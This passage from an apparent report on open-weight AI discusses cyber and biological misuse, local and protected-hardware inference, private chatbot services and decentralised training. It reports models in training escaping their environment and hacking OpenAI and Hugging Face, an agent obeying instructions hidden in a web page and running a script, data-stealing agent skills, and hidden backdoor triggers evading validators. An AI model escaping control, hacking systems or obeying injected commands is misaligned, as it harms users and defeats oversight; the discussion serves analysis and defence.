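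Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to prepare. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. They will need to keep doing this, because closed models are still improving. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. If the lag stays the same, people will be able to download models with similar skills sometime in 2027.

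### Where are the attacks?

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who has helped build Ai2's open models, replied to Anthropic in an essay, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He saw little public evidence of serious attacks using GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), he thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Lambert is right to ask for evidence of harm, since a high score in a simulation doesn't show that anyone has been attacked. But it's hard to know what a lack of reported cases means. Anthropic was able to document criminals using Claude because it could examine what they did on its servers. A gang that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines leaves no such record with a provider. If the gang locked a hospital's files, the hospital would know it had been attacked, but investigators might never learn which model the gang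 had used unless they seized its computers or someone confessed.

How reassuring the silence should be therefore depends on how likely investigators were to trace a serious attack to the model. Suppose a hospital director thinks there is a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 has contributed to serious attacks. If investigators had an 80% chance of publicly tracing one to the model, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 17%. If they had only a 10% chance, her estimate should fall only to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth after only five weeks.

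Reports on GLM-5.3 in late October, including AsiaOne's and Pogorelec's, still described simulated attacks. Better evidence would come from counting real attacks, whatever tools the attackers used. If break-ins at hospitals rose sharply soon after capable open models appeared, and rose most among previously unskilled gangs, that would suggest the models were helping, even if nobody could prove it in a single case. If the numbers stayed flat for a year, Lambert's argument would be much stronger than it was in October.

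The tests so far indicate that GLM-5.3 gave anyone who can afford the machines to run it a skill that Anthropic had withheld, so gangs can do more than they could in July. There is no good estimate of how many more attacks will succeed as a result.

### When the defenders needed an open model

In the best-known case of an open model helping defenders, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models' filters had blocked its questions. The break-in was the work of closed models that OpenAI was training by having them attempt tasks and rewarding whatever worked. Some of them broke out of their training environment, hacked OpenAI's internal systems and then got into Hugging Face, according to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*.

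The filters probably failed because a request to explain an attack looks much like a request to help with one. Filters strict enough to stop most criminals will sometimes stop defenders too. A hospital under attack can't wait several days for a company to approve its account, but it can use an open model without anyone's approval.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, who called this overstated. Papadatos said a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face's experience with the filters is just as relevant even though its business depends on open models.

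Both men may be right about different organisations. A software maker can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws before it ships a product, so each fix protects every customer who installs the product. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.8 at spotting flaws, for $0.15 per correct finding instead of $1.04. Semgrep sells tools for checking code, and in its test both models missed about 86% of the flaws. The lower price still matters to volunteers who maintain free software. The hospital, however, benefits only once somebody there installs the fixes, and its old equipment may not accept them.

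Companies with closed models could meet some of defenders' need for capable AI by approving them in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their most capable models for security work. Hugging Face could probably register, but a small clinic with one IT worker may not think of it until it is under attack. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from criminals may take money and attention away from repairing weak systems. Hospitals need those repairs whether or not governments restrict open models, since GLM-5.3 is already out.

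### Biological weapons

The same framework gives a more worrying result for biology, even though the evidence of added risk is weaker. The fear is that a model could help someone without specialist training make and spread a dangerous virus.

People can already read much of the relevant science in journals, so a model that repeats it adds little. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues gave participants a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safeguards and asked them to plan how to obtain a pandemic virus. The model helped some of them get most of the information they would need. But the study had no comparison group using the internet alone, so it couldn't measure how much risk the model added. The research organisation RAND included such a group in a 2024 study, and teams with a language model produced no more viable plans than teams without one.

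Making a virus also takes much more than a plan. The research group Active Site reported a trial in 2026 in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks on harmless tasks resembling steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the difference could have been due to chance.

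This is reassuring about the mid-2025 models that the participants used. Open models have since improved a great deal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 is equally good at biology, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already added stricter biological safeguards to their hosted models in mid-2025 because they couldn't rule out serious help to amateurs. Nobody can impose such safeguards on everyone who downloads a model.

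Existing defences against biological weapons are mostly physical. An amateur still needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and many companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. But a successful biological attack would be much harder to defend against than a software attack. A company can send out a browser fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and must then reach billions of people. A small increase in the chance of a pandemic could therefore outweigh a large increase in ordinary hacking. Hardly anybody knows how much open models increase that chance, and researchers can't safely test the last steps of making a weapon.

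### Safeguards that survive a download

Any protection that survives a download has to be in the weights themselves or in the decision about when to publish them.

One approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, much as Stability AI did with sexual images. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on tests of the subject and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than it takes to undo ordinary refusals.

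A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as a scientific paper, though the amateurs who most need help are the least likely to know which papers to supply. The experiment also used much smaller models than GLM-5.3, and a large model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering still seems well suited to biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised and few ordinary users would miss it.

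Withholding knowledge from a model is less promising as a defence against hacking, because programmers need the same knowledge to write secure software as to break into it. A developer can instead limit how much a model practises attacks. GLM-5.3 had the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so its extra skill came from later training, which Z.ai could have left out. But that would have left small security teams with a weaker tool, and another company could still have paid to add the training to GLM-5.2's public weights.

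Before publishing a model, developers can also test how dangerous it could become if someone modified it. In August 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It found that the altered model was still less capable than its closed o3 model and added little to what other open models could do in biology. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and comparing a new model only with existing open models can miss risk that builds up over successive releases.

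Z.ai's two-week delay was a modest form of staged release, in which a developer lets a few partners or hosted users try a model before everyone gets the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months and found no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show the delay prevented misuse, since GPT-2 was weak and criminals may have had little use for it.

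A delay helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. Two weeks may be enough for a browser company to repair a serious bug, but not for every hospital to install the repair. Xiao and colleagues point out that the repair also gives attackers clues about the flaw. A longer delay would help more, especially if the developer first offered the model through a hosted service, where it could watch for abuse and correct faults. The dissident and the novelist would lose little by waiting six months for a model's weights, since they could keep using the previous open model. Small security teams would lose more, unless they were among the partners.

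## Running models at home or in protected hardware

Publishing a model's weights helps a dissident only if she has access to a computer that can run them. The leading open-weight models are far too big for her laptop, so she has to run a smaller one or use somebody else's machine. If her main worry is that others will read her questions, the choice depends on whether that machine can keep them secret.

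### What fits on a laptop

A model usually runs at a comfortable speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, such as the memory on a graphics card. The space they need is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each one. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, but users can round them to 4 bits, which saves three quarters of the space and usually costs a little accuracy. For a model with 35 billion weights, the sum is:

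35 billion × 4 bits = 140 billion bits = 17.5 billion bytes, or 17.5 gigabytes

That fits on the 24-gigabyte graphics card of an expensive laptop and leaves 6.5 gigabytes for the conversation, which takes up more memory as it grows. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion weights, so even at 4 bits per weight it would need about 350 gigabytes, or fifteen such cards.

In the newsletter *Conversations-32*, figue estimates that hardware comparable to Anthropic's $2,400-a-year Claude Max subscription would cost about $250,000. Spread over five years, that is roughly 20 times the subscription price, before electricity and repairs, and the model would still be worse. This is one writer's rough figure for a single user. A dissident working alone would have to bear the whole cost, which a newsroom could divide among its staff.

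### Buterin's laptop

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to find out how much he could do without sending his data to anyone. His post *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes tests of two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5 on three computers. The table shows how many tokens each produced per second. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

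| Computer | 35 billion weights | 122 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 graphics card, 24 GB | 90 | Does not fit |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro, 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

Buterin finds anything slower than 50 tokens per second too annoying to use. Speed matters more when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, as many do. Generating 2,000 tokens takes about 22 seconds at 90 tokens per second and nearly two minutes at 18. The machines with more memory can hold the bigger model but don't run it fast enough for him.

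The smaller model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake at the first attempt, but failed repeatedly at a harder cryptography programming task. Buterin tried to write that code by hand, then gave up and sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. The small model also put the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back at 312.5 kilometres instead of 2,768. He concludes that a laptop can already handle limited jobs such as transcription, translation and summarising, but that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most, including writing code.

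Small models improve quickly, so these particular failures will become outdated. But hosted models improve too, and someone as determined as Buterin still needed one. The nurse could write her strike letter with his setup. She should be more careful about asking it what the law allows, because she could lose her job if its answer were as wrong as the one about walking distance.

For people who can't afford such a laptop, Buterin suggests that a group of friends buy one powerful computer and connect to it over the internet. Whoever looks after that computer could read the others' questions, which may be fine among friends but is less private than running a model locally.

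### What still gets out

A local model sends nothing to its developer, but the programs around it may still send out a lot of data, most obviously through web searches. Buterin keeps a copy of Wikipedia and a collection of manuals on his disk so that the model has to search the web less often. He would also like to send searches through Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from, but hadn't set this up when he wrote.

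Agents can leak much more, since they read files and messages and act on what they find. A language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions hidden in an email or web page. Buterin quotes security researchers who asked OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to summarise some web pages. One page contained a command to download a script, and the agent downloaded and ran it. People also extend agents with "skills", text files of instructions that often come with small programs. One skill silently sent users' data to its author's server, and the researchers found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the skills they had seen. If the dissident installed such a skill, her protest plan could end up with a stranger even though the model ran on her laptop.

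Buterin defends against this in two ways. He runs most of his AI programs in a sandbox, where they can see only one folder and whatever else he shares. He also wrote a program that controls the model's access to his email and Signal accounts. The model can read his messages and write to him, but he must approve any message to someone else. When he tested this by asking for a scam email, the model refused the first time and warned him the second time. He still wants a person to approve each message, because a cleverer attack might fool the model. He suggests a similar rule for a cryptocurrency wallet, where the agent could spend perhaps $100 a day without approval.

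He reasons that people and models make different mistakes, so an attacker would have to fool both. This works only if the person reads what they approve, and someone who confirms forty messages a day will probably stop reading them.

Ordinary mistakes cause leaks too. Zujkowski (2025), in *Building a Privacy-First AI Lab*, describes a home system that seemed private for six months, until a check of the network traffic showed that the model server was accepting connections from every device in the house, including the smart appliances. Anyone who had broken into one of those appliances could have used the model, and a less experienced owner might never have checked the traffic.

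Owning the machine isn't enough to keep data private. A professional service might protect some people's data better than they can themselves, but only if the service can't read it.

### How a protected server works

The Human Rights Foundation offers activists a kind of protected hardware called a trusted execution environment, which encrypts its memory to keep the machine's operator from reading it. Security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this design separates the company that runs the chip, such as Microsoft, from the company that secures it, such as AMD.

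Researchers at Stanford built a prototype chat service on such hardware, named Secure Minions. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe how it works. If the man with the symptom used it, his question would travel like this:

1. His computer and the protected processor agree on a secret key that they use only for this conversation.
2. The processor and the graphics chip each send a signed report. It states that the chip is genuine, that its protected mode is on, and which program the processor has loaded. The manufacturers put the signing keys into the chips at the factory.
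3. His computer checks the signatures. It also compares the program's "fingerprint", a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, with one that the service has published. If anything doesn't match, it sends nothing.
4. His computer encrypts the question. The provider's ordinary servers can pass it along but can't read it.
5. The protected hardware decrypts the question, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

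The second and third steps are called attestation. Text is now decrypted inside hardware that should run only the program the user's computer has checked, instead of on the provider's ordinary server. The model still works on readable text, but only inside that hardware.

A fingerprint identifies the program that is running but doesn't show whether it is harmless. A server running the published program will pass attestation even if that program saves every question to disk. Somebody therefore has to read the code, and the man with the symptom will rely on researchers to do so.

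Anyone who runs a model in protected hardware must also trust the chip makers. Biderman and colleagues joke that "in Jensen and Lisa we trust", meaning the heads of Nvidia and AMD. Their prototype ran on Microsoft's cloud and used some closed Microsoft code they couldn't inspect, so its users would have had to trust Microsoft as well.

This protection slows models surprisingly little. Checking the hardware added two to six seconds at the start of each conversation. After that, the main slowdown came from encrypting all data moving between the processor and the graphics chip. With 4 to 16 requests running at once, which the researchers consider typical for chat, a model with 3 billion weights ran about 28.5% slower and one with 8 billion about 4.6% slower. Averaged over different loads, a model with 32 billion weights answered only 0.3% fewer questions per second. Bigger models slow down less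 because they spend most of their time calculating, which the protection doesn't slow.

The performance loss was much larger when the researchers ran 32 or more requests together, which a provider might want to do to save money. They also tested only one graphics chip at a time. A model the size of GLM-5.3 needs several, and the traffic between them needs protection too, so these figures may understate the performance loss for the largest models.

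### Apple, Confer and Meta

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for the models on its phones and computers. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists the system's five requirements. A server must use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards. Technical limits, not just company policy, must enforce the privacy promises. Staff must have no special access, even to repair a fault. An attacker must not be able to single out one person's requests. Outsiders must be able to check all this.

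In 2026 Apple began running part of the service on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced. This raises the question of whether Google can see users' data. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple keeps its own record of the hardware instead of relying on Google's word. Any software that could leak users' data also needs confirmation from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who compromised only one of Google, Intel or Nvidia would fail the check. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* reports that Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

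Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, runs a chatbot service called Confer. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, says all of it is open source, including the language models, and users can verify that the servers run the published software. Marlinspike compares an ordinary chatbot to "a huge group chat" because so many people besides the user may see the conversation. He says even he can't read what Confer's users write.

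Meta's Incognito Chat lets users talk privately to the company's AI assistant. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains that the service uses protected AMD and Nvidia chips and handles only text. It runs on Private Processing, the system Meta built to let AI summarise encrypted WhatsApp messages.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Confer | Meta Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
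| What can the operator read? | Apple says it neither stores requests nor has access to them | Marlinspike says he can't read conversations | Meta designed it so that its administrators can't read messages |
| What can outsiders check? | Published programs and, for researchers, live servers in a research mode | All the software, and whether the servers are running it | Attestation reports and an outside audit of the underlying system, though rebuilding the exact program from its code is difficult |
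| Which models does it offer? | Apple's own, built with the technology behind Google's Gemini | Open models | Meta's own |

The row about reading covers only the text. An operator who can't read the text can usually still see that an account exists, when it connects and roughly how much it sends. A record that the dissident used a private AI service at two in the morning before a protest might be enough to harm her.

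Most users will leave the checking to their device. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, explains that Apple publishes every production version of its server software in a public log, and that users' devices will communicate only with servers running a listed version. This makes it risky for Apple to secretly run a version that spies on users, because it would have to publish that version or change the devices. But the company being checked normally supplies the app that does the checking, so users also need some assurance about the app. Confer's open code helps, provided people install the version that researchers have examined.

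### How the protection can fail

The security company Trail of Bits examined Private Processing before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the company found 28 problems, eight of which could have let an attacker bypass the system's privacy protections.

One flaw was that the server loaded some of its settings after the hardware had taken the program's fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have received the correct fingerprint. Another flaw was that the signed reports contained nothing to show they were recent. An attacker who broke into one protected server once could have kept its report and secret keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and collected messages from phones that took it for the real one.

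Meta fixed both. In all, it fully resolved 16 of the problems before launch, partly resolved four and chose to leave eight minor ones. Trail of Bits blamed Meta's implementation rather than the basic idea of protected hardware, and thought other companies were likely to make the same mistakes. The audit is evidence that outside checking works, and a reason to be wary of any private AI service that hasn't had a similar examination.

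Researchers have also published physical attacks on the protected modes of both AMD and Intel chips. These generally require physical access to the machine, so they are little use to a remote hacker, but the provider, or the data centre it rents from, has that access. An attacker who takes a secret key from one genuine chip may also be able to sign false reports elsewhere, so Meta had to add controls on which processors users' phones should trust. Apple's separate record of its hardware probably serves a similar purpose.

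Critics therefore doubt that users should rely on this hardware when the provider is the threat. A technologist who writes as dkg argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that such systems have shaky foundations, "especially against adversaries as powerful as Meta themselves". People who want AI in their private chats, dkg argues, should run it locally. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also find AI that runs entirely on the user's device less worrying.

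Buterin agrees that people break this hardware "all the time", but would still use it when his laptop isn't good enough, because it greatly reduces what leaks. That seems the more sensible standard, since the realistic alternative for most people is an ordinary hosted chatbot, whose provider can read their questions without an attack. If the nurse's employer subpoenaed a service that kept no readable copy of her conversation, the service could hand over her account details but not her angry letter. If it received an order to preserve chat logs, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would have little to preserve. The protection is weaker against a spy agency that can tamper with machines in the data centre, and the dissident may have to plan for one.

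Running a model locally also keeps questions off the network, where someone could record the encrypted traffic today and keep it in case the encryption fails later. Better chips can't remove this advantage. In Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether AI's advances in mathematics would break cryptography, and Marlinspike answered, "I don't know."

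### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption, the method Stallman mentioned for calculating with unreadable data, would remove the need to trust the chip. In a toy example, someone who wants a server to add 3 and 4 without seeing them multiplies both by a secret number, say 50, and sends 150 and 200. The server adds these to get 350, and the sender divides by 50 to get 7. Real systems use far stronger encryption and also allow multiplication, so in principle a server could run a language model on an encrypted question and return an encrypted answer.

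Homomorphic encryption makes every step of the computation far slower, and each encrypted number takes up much more space than the original. In one recent experiment with a model of roughly 8 billion weights, eight gaming graphics cards took 33 seconds to produce each token, even though only the last 128 tokens of the prompt were encrypted. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take almost three hours. Buterin's laptop would write 300 tokens with a much larger model in under four seconds. He points out that anyone who can afford to run a model this way on a server can currently afford to run the same model at home. He hopes this will change, but for now homomorphic encryption doesn't let the dissident use any model that her laptop can't already run.

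The nurse could instead use a local model together with a remote one. Buterin suggests that the local model should handle each task first and call a stronger remote model only when necessary, after removing private details from the question. He would add anonymous paid access, with penalties for abuse, so that the provider couldn't link her questions to each other. Her local model could easily delete her colleague's name and the hospital's, but it might have trouble removing private details from a question that depends on them, such as whether three particular wards can lawfully strike on the same night.

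### Privacy without control

Protected hosting weakens part of the privacy argument for open models, the claim that people must run a model themselves to take away the provider's ability to read their data. Good protected hardware also removes most of that ability, and it works just as well with a closed model. Irregular and Anthropic have described a design in which the hardware protects the user's data from the cloud company and keeps the model's weights confidential. Users of such a system get privacy but no copy of the model to study, change or keep.

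The novelist's other complaints about hosted AI would remain, though attestation might help a little with secret changes. If the fingerprint covers the weights and any hidden instructions as well as the program, her computer can detect when the provider alters them. But attestation can't show whether the dialogue will get worse, or let her keep using the old version.

She could get more control by renting a protected server and installing an open-weight model on it herself. The server's owner couldn't easily read her drafts, and she could fine-tune the model or move it to another company. Stallman recommends something similar for people without their own hardware, but he assumed less secrecy than a protected server provides. This setup takes skill and money, and it doesn't solve the dissident's problem of access.

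Critics of open models complain instead that a provider that can't read conversations can't check them for misuse either. When Marlinspike announced that he would also build Confer's technology into Meta's AI, the security specialist Alec Muffett predicted a "safety regulatory meltdown" (*Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*).

Marlinspike regards the loss of monitoring as an improvement. He said in the interview with Cowen that AI companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers, and that this is becoming the largest system of mass surveillance in history. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports that he proposes monitoring the models instead of the people. Laboratories would train narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, then use them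 to check the general models.

That could help with models that deceive their users or break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. It would do much less about people who misuse a model that is working properly. The man in Florida whom OpenAI reported to the FBI would have gone unnoticed, because the danger came from his behaviour rather than the model's.

Some safeguards would still work. The model would still refuse the requests it was trained to refuse, and the provider could run an automatic filter inside the protected hardware that blocks a request without showing it to anyone. The filter could also report that an account had triggered it ten times, without revealing what the user wrote, as long as the published program disclosed this reporting. Incognito Chat also can't be used to make fake pictures of people like the teacher, because Meta chose to have it handle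 only text. But no reviewer could read the rest of a conversation to decide whether a threat was real or part of a novel, and investigators would find it harder to use what they learned from one case to catch later ones.

The provider of a closed model running in protected hardware could also still correct or withdraw it. Critics who worry most about models that nobody can recall should therefore prefer protected hosting to open weights. For critics who worry more about undetected abuse, the two options differ much less, and a private service might be worse if it runs a more capable model than any laptop can hold.

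## How decentralised AI projects handle privacy and misuse

Venice, the chatbot service for which Erik Voorhees wrote his essay on separating mind and state, forwards its customers' questions to machines owned by other firms. Other projects pay strangers to run models or to train new ones together over the internet. All of them present themselves as alternatives to a few large AI companies, but they differ in who can read a question, who sets the rules and can change the model, and whether anyone could stop the teacher's former pupil or answer to her in court.

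### Four kinds of privacy at Venice

If the nurse asks Venice about her strike, her question goes first to Venice's server, which passes it to a machine that runs the model. According to Venice's *Privacy*, a page for software developers, Venice's server normally stores neither the question nor the answer. The rest of the handling depends on the model she picks, because each has its own privacy mode.

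| Mode | Could Venice read the question? | Who else could read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Yes, as it passes through | The company that provides the model, though Venice doesn't tell it who is asking |
| Private | Yes, as it passes through | The owner of the machine, whose contract forbids keeping it |
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, as it passes through | Nobody, if the protected hardware works |
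| End-to-end encrypted | No | Nobody, if the protected hardware works |

In Private mode, the machine needs readable text, so its owner could copy her question. NEAR AI, which runs protected hardware for Venice, points out that the machine receives one conversation without her identity or her earlier chats. This is more private than an ordinary account, though the question itself may still identify her. The podcast Own Your Mind calls this arrangement "policy-based privacy", since she has to trust Venice and the machine's owner to keep their promises.

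Venice added its two stronger privacy modes in March 2026, around the time of a discussion published as AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy*. For nearly two years before that, customers had to rely on the company's promises. In the encrypted mode, Venice passes along text it can't read, but users lose web search and memory, which need readable text outside the secure hardware. Both modes work only with text models, according to Venice's *TEE E2EE Models*.

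Like other private services, Venice may still keep records of when and how a user used it. These records can include the person's account or cryptocurrency wallet, their IP address, the time of each request, the model they chose and the number of tokens.

### No filters, and no longer only open models

Venice pledged to offer only open models when it launched in 2024, but it has since dropped that policy. Delphi Digital, a cryptocurrency research firm, lists the closed models Claude, GPT and Gemini among Venice's offerings, alongside the open models DeepSeek and Llama. Venice's Anonymous mode suits the closed models, whose developers will not let Venice run them on machines of its choice.

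On Venice, the choice between a closed model and an open one matters more for control than for privacy. If a novelist sends a torture scene to Claude through Venice, Anthropic doesn't learn her name, but it still decides whether Claude will write the scene. It can also change the model or stop supplying Venice. If she picks DeepSeek, whose weights are open, Venice can move the model to another machine, and she can find the same weights at another host.

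Delphi Digital also reports that Venice has no built-in content filters and that users steer a model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. But Venice can't remove Claude's trained-in refusals or Anthropic's own checks, so "uncensored" describes only part of what it sells.

Venice's encrypted mode handles only text, so the pupil's request for a video would reach Venice in readable form. Venice could technically screen requests for sexual pictures of real people. It could also close his account, but it would struggle to confirm the teacher's complaint afterwards if it had kept no record of what he made. In encrypted text conversations, Venice would have to rely on the model's refusals or on a filter inside the protected hardware.

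Venice is at least a company, with investors and a product at stake. The teacher may not win a case against it, but she or a regulator would know whom to contact.

### Renting a machine from a stranger

Some networks operate, or try to operate, without a company between users and the AI models. Yellow's *Can Decentralized AI Keep Your Prompts Private?* describes the usual arrangement. People who own graphics chips offer to run models for payment and lock up some of the network's tokens as a deposit, called a stake. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, records the stakes and payments but not the users' questions. An owner who breaks the rules can lose the stake, a penalty called slashing.

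Slashing works when someone can prove the offence. If a machine goes offline, everyone notices, and if it returns nonsense, another machine can repeat the calculation. But the machine's owner can copy the nurse's letter without leaving evidence, so the threat of losing a stake does little to protect her, and only protected hardware would stop the copying.

The podcast Own Your Mind put Morpheus, a network that sells inference from independent machines, at the same privacy level as Venice's Private mode because, at the time, the people who ran the machines could read what users sent.

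The nurse would still gain some privacy from Morpheus. No single company would collect months of her conversations, and her employer's lawyers would have trouble finding out which machine had answered her. The dissident has more reason to be careful, because her government could join such a network, offer fast machines at a low price, and read whatever users sent to them. Venice can at least choose its suppliers and hold them to a contract, but a contract with an anonymous owner offers little protection.

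A network of this kind also makes it easier to get round a refusal. If one owner won't run the pupil's request, the pupil can send it to another.

### How strangers train a model together

In ordinary training, each machine works on different text, and the machines combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step. That is practical inside a data centre. A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows why it fails over a home connection. For a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-V3, each machine must send and receive a 32-bit number for every weight. At 60 million bits per second, one exchange takes:

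2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek-V3's training involved about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last roughly 5,000 years.

The main solution is to exchange changes less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. In its inventors' tests, sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality. The loss grows as more sites join, though. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the computing power by a third. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing as a data centre for the same result.

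Covenant AI, the company behind *Covenant-72B*, combined this with heavy compression. Each site trained alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. Its software then divided the resulting changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position:

- an uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
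- a compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Compression made the block about 146 times smaller. The software saved most of what compression left out and added it to the next update, so small changes still took effect eventually. An exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent around 94% of the time training.

Since anyone with suitable hardware could join, participants might have sent useless updates or copied someone else's work to collect the payment. A program called a validator therefore tested a sample of the updates on small pieces of text to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also assigned each participant texts to train on, and gave a negative score if the participant's update helped more with random text than with the assigned text. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted about 17.

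These checks are better at catching cheating than sabotage. An update that taught the model a hidden trigger, like the ones in *Sleeper Agents*, might still improve its predictions on ordinary text. Covenant's software limited the size of each participant's update, which makes sabotage harder for one person but doesn't rule it out.

### What joint training has produced

The table compares three models trained over the internet with one that Meta trained in the usual way. MMLU is an exam covering many academic subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Covenant's team ran all these tests itself.

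| Model and organiser | Weights | Training text | Participants | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved contributors, up to 14 sites at once | 32.7% |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved contributors | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Open to anyone with the hardware; at least 70 over the whole run | 67.1% |
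| Llama 2 70B, Meta | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | One company | 65.6% |

Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. The model scored no better than chance, though that score comes from the first stage of an unfinished project. Covenant-72B is a clear advance on both earlier efforts, but it only caught up with Llama 2, which Meta had released more than two years earlier, in 2023.

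Prime Intellect has also decentralised a later stage of training, in which a model practises solving problems and learns from its successful attempts. This stage needs much less communication between machines than ordinary training, because they can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines helped to train INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights. The company then trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Decentralisation is probably still a handicap for bigger projects, since even a company that exists to promote it seems to prefer a single site for them.

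In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest joint training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, trained with roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, falls within the range of those runs. The computing power used by joint projects had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the biggest companies. If both trends continued, the joint projects would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to do so within the decade, because they would have to attract an enormous number of chips.

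Joint training projects could still get much bigger. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to carry out 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is roughly the number used to train GPT-4, and twice the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. If volunteers trained a model that large, a regulator would have to decide which of the thousands of them should do the safety tests. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres are convenient for governments to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to few companies. Joint training makes that approach less effective, though every large project so far has had an identifiable organiser.

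Joint training doesn't keep users' questions private. The machines that trained Covenant-72B processed text from the web, not conversations with users. Once the weights are public, the nurse's privacy depends entirely on where she runs them. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model needs 36 gigabytes, too much for the graphics card in Buterin's laptop, so she would probably send her questions to a host. Joint training can offer her a supply of open models that doesn't depend on Meta or Moonshot continuing to give theirs away.

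### Three keys

Covenant trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in tokens called TAO. Bittensor consists of "subnets", separate projects that each have their own owner and token. On 9 April 2026, a month after describing its model, Covenant left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's promise that nobody controls the network "a lie".

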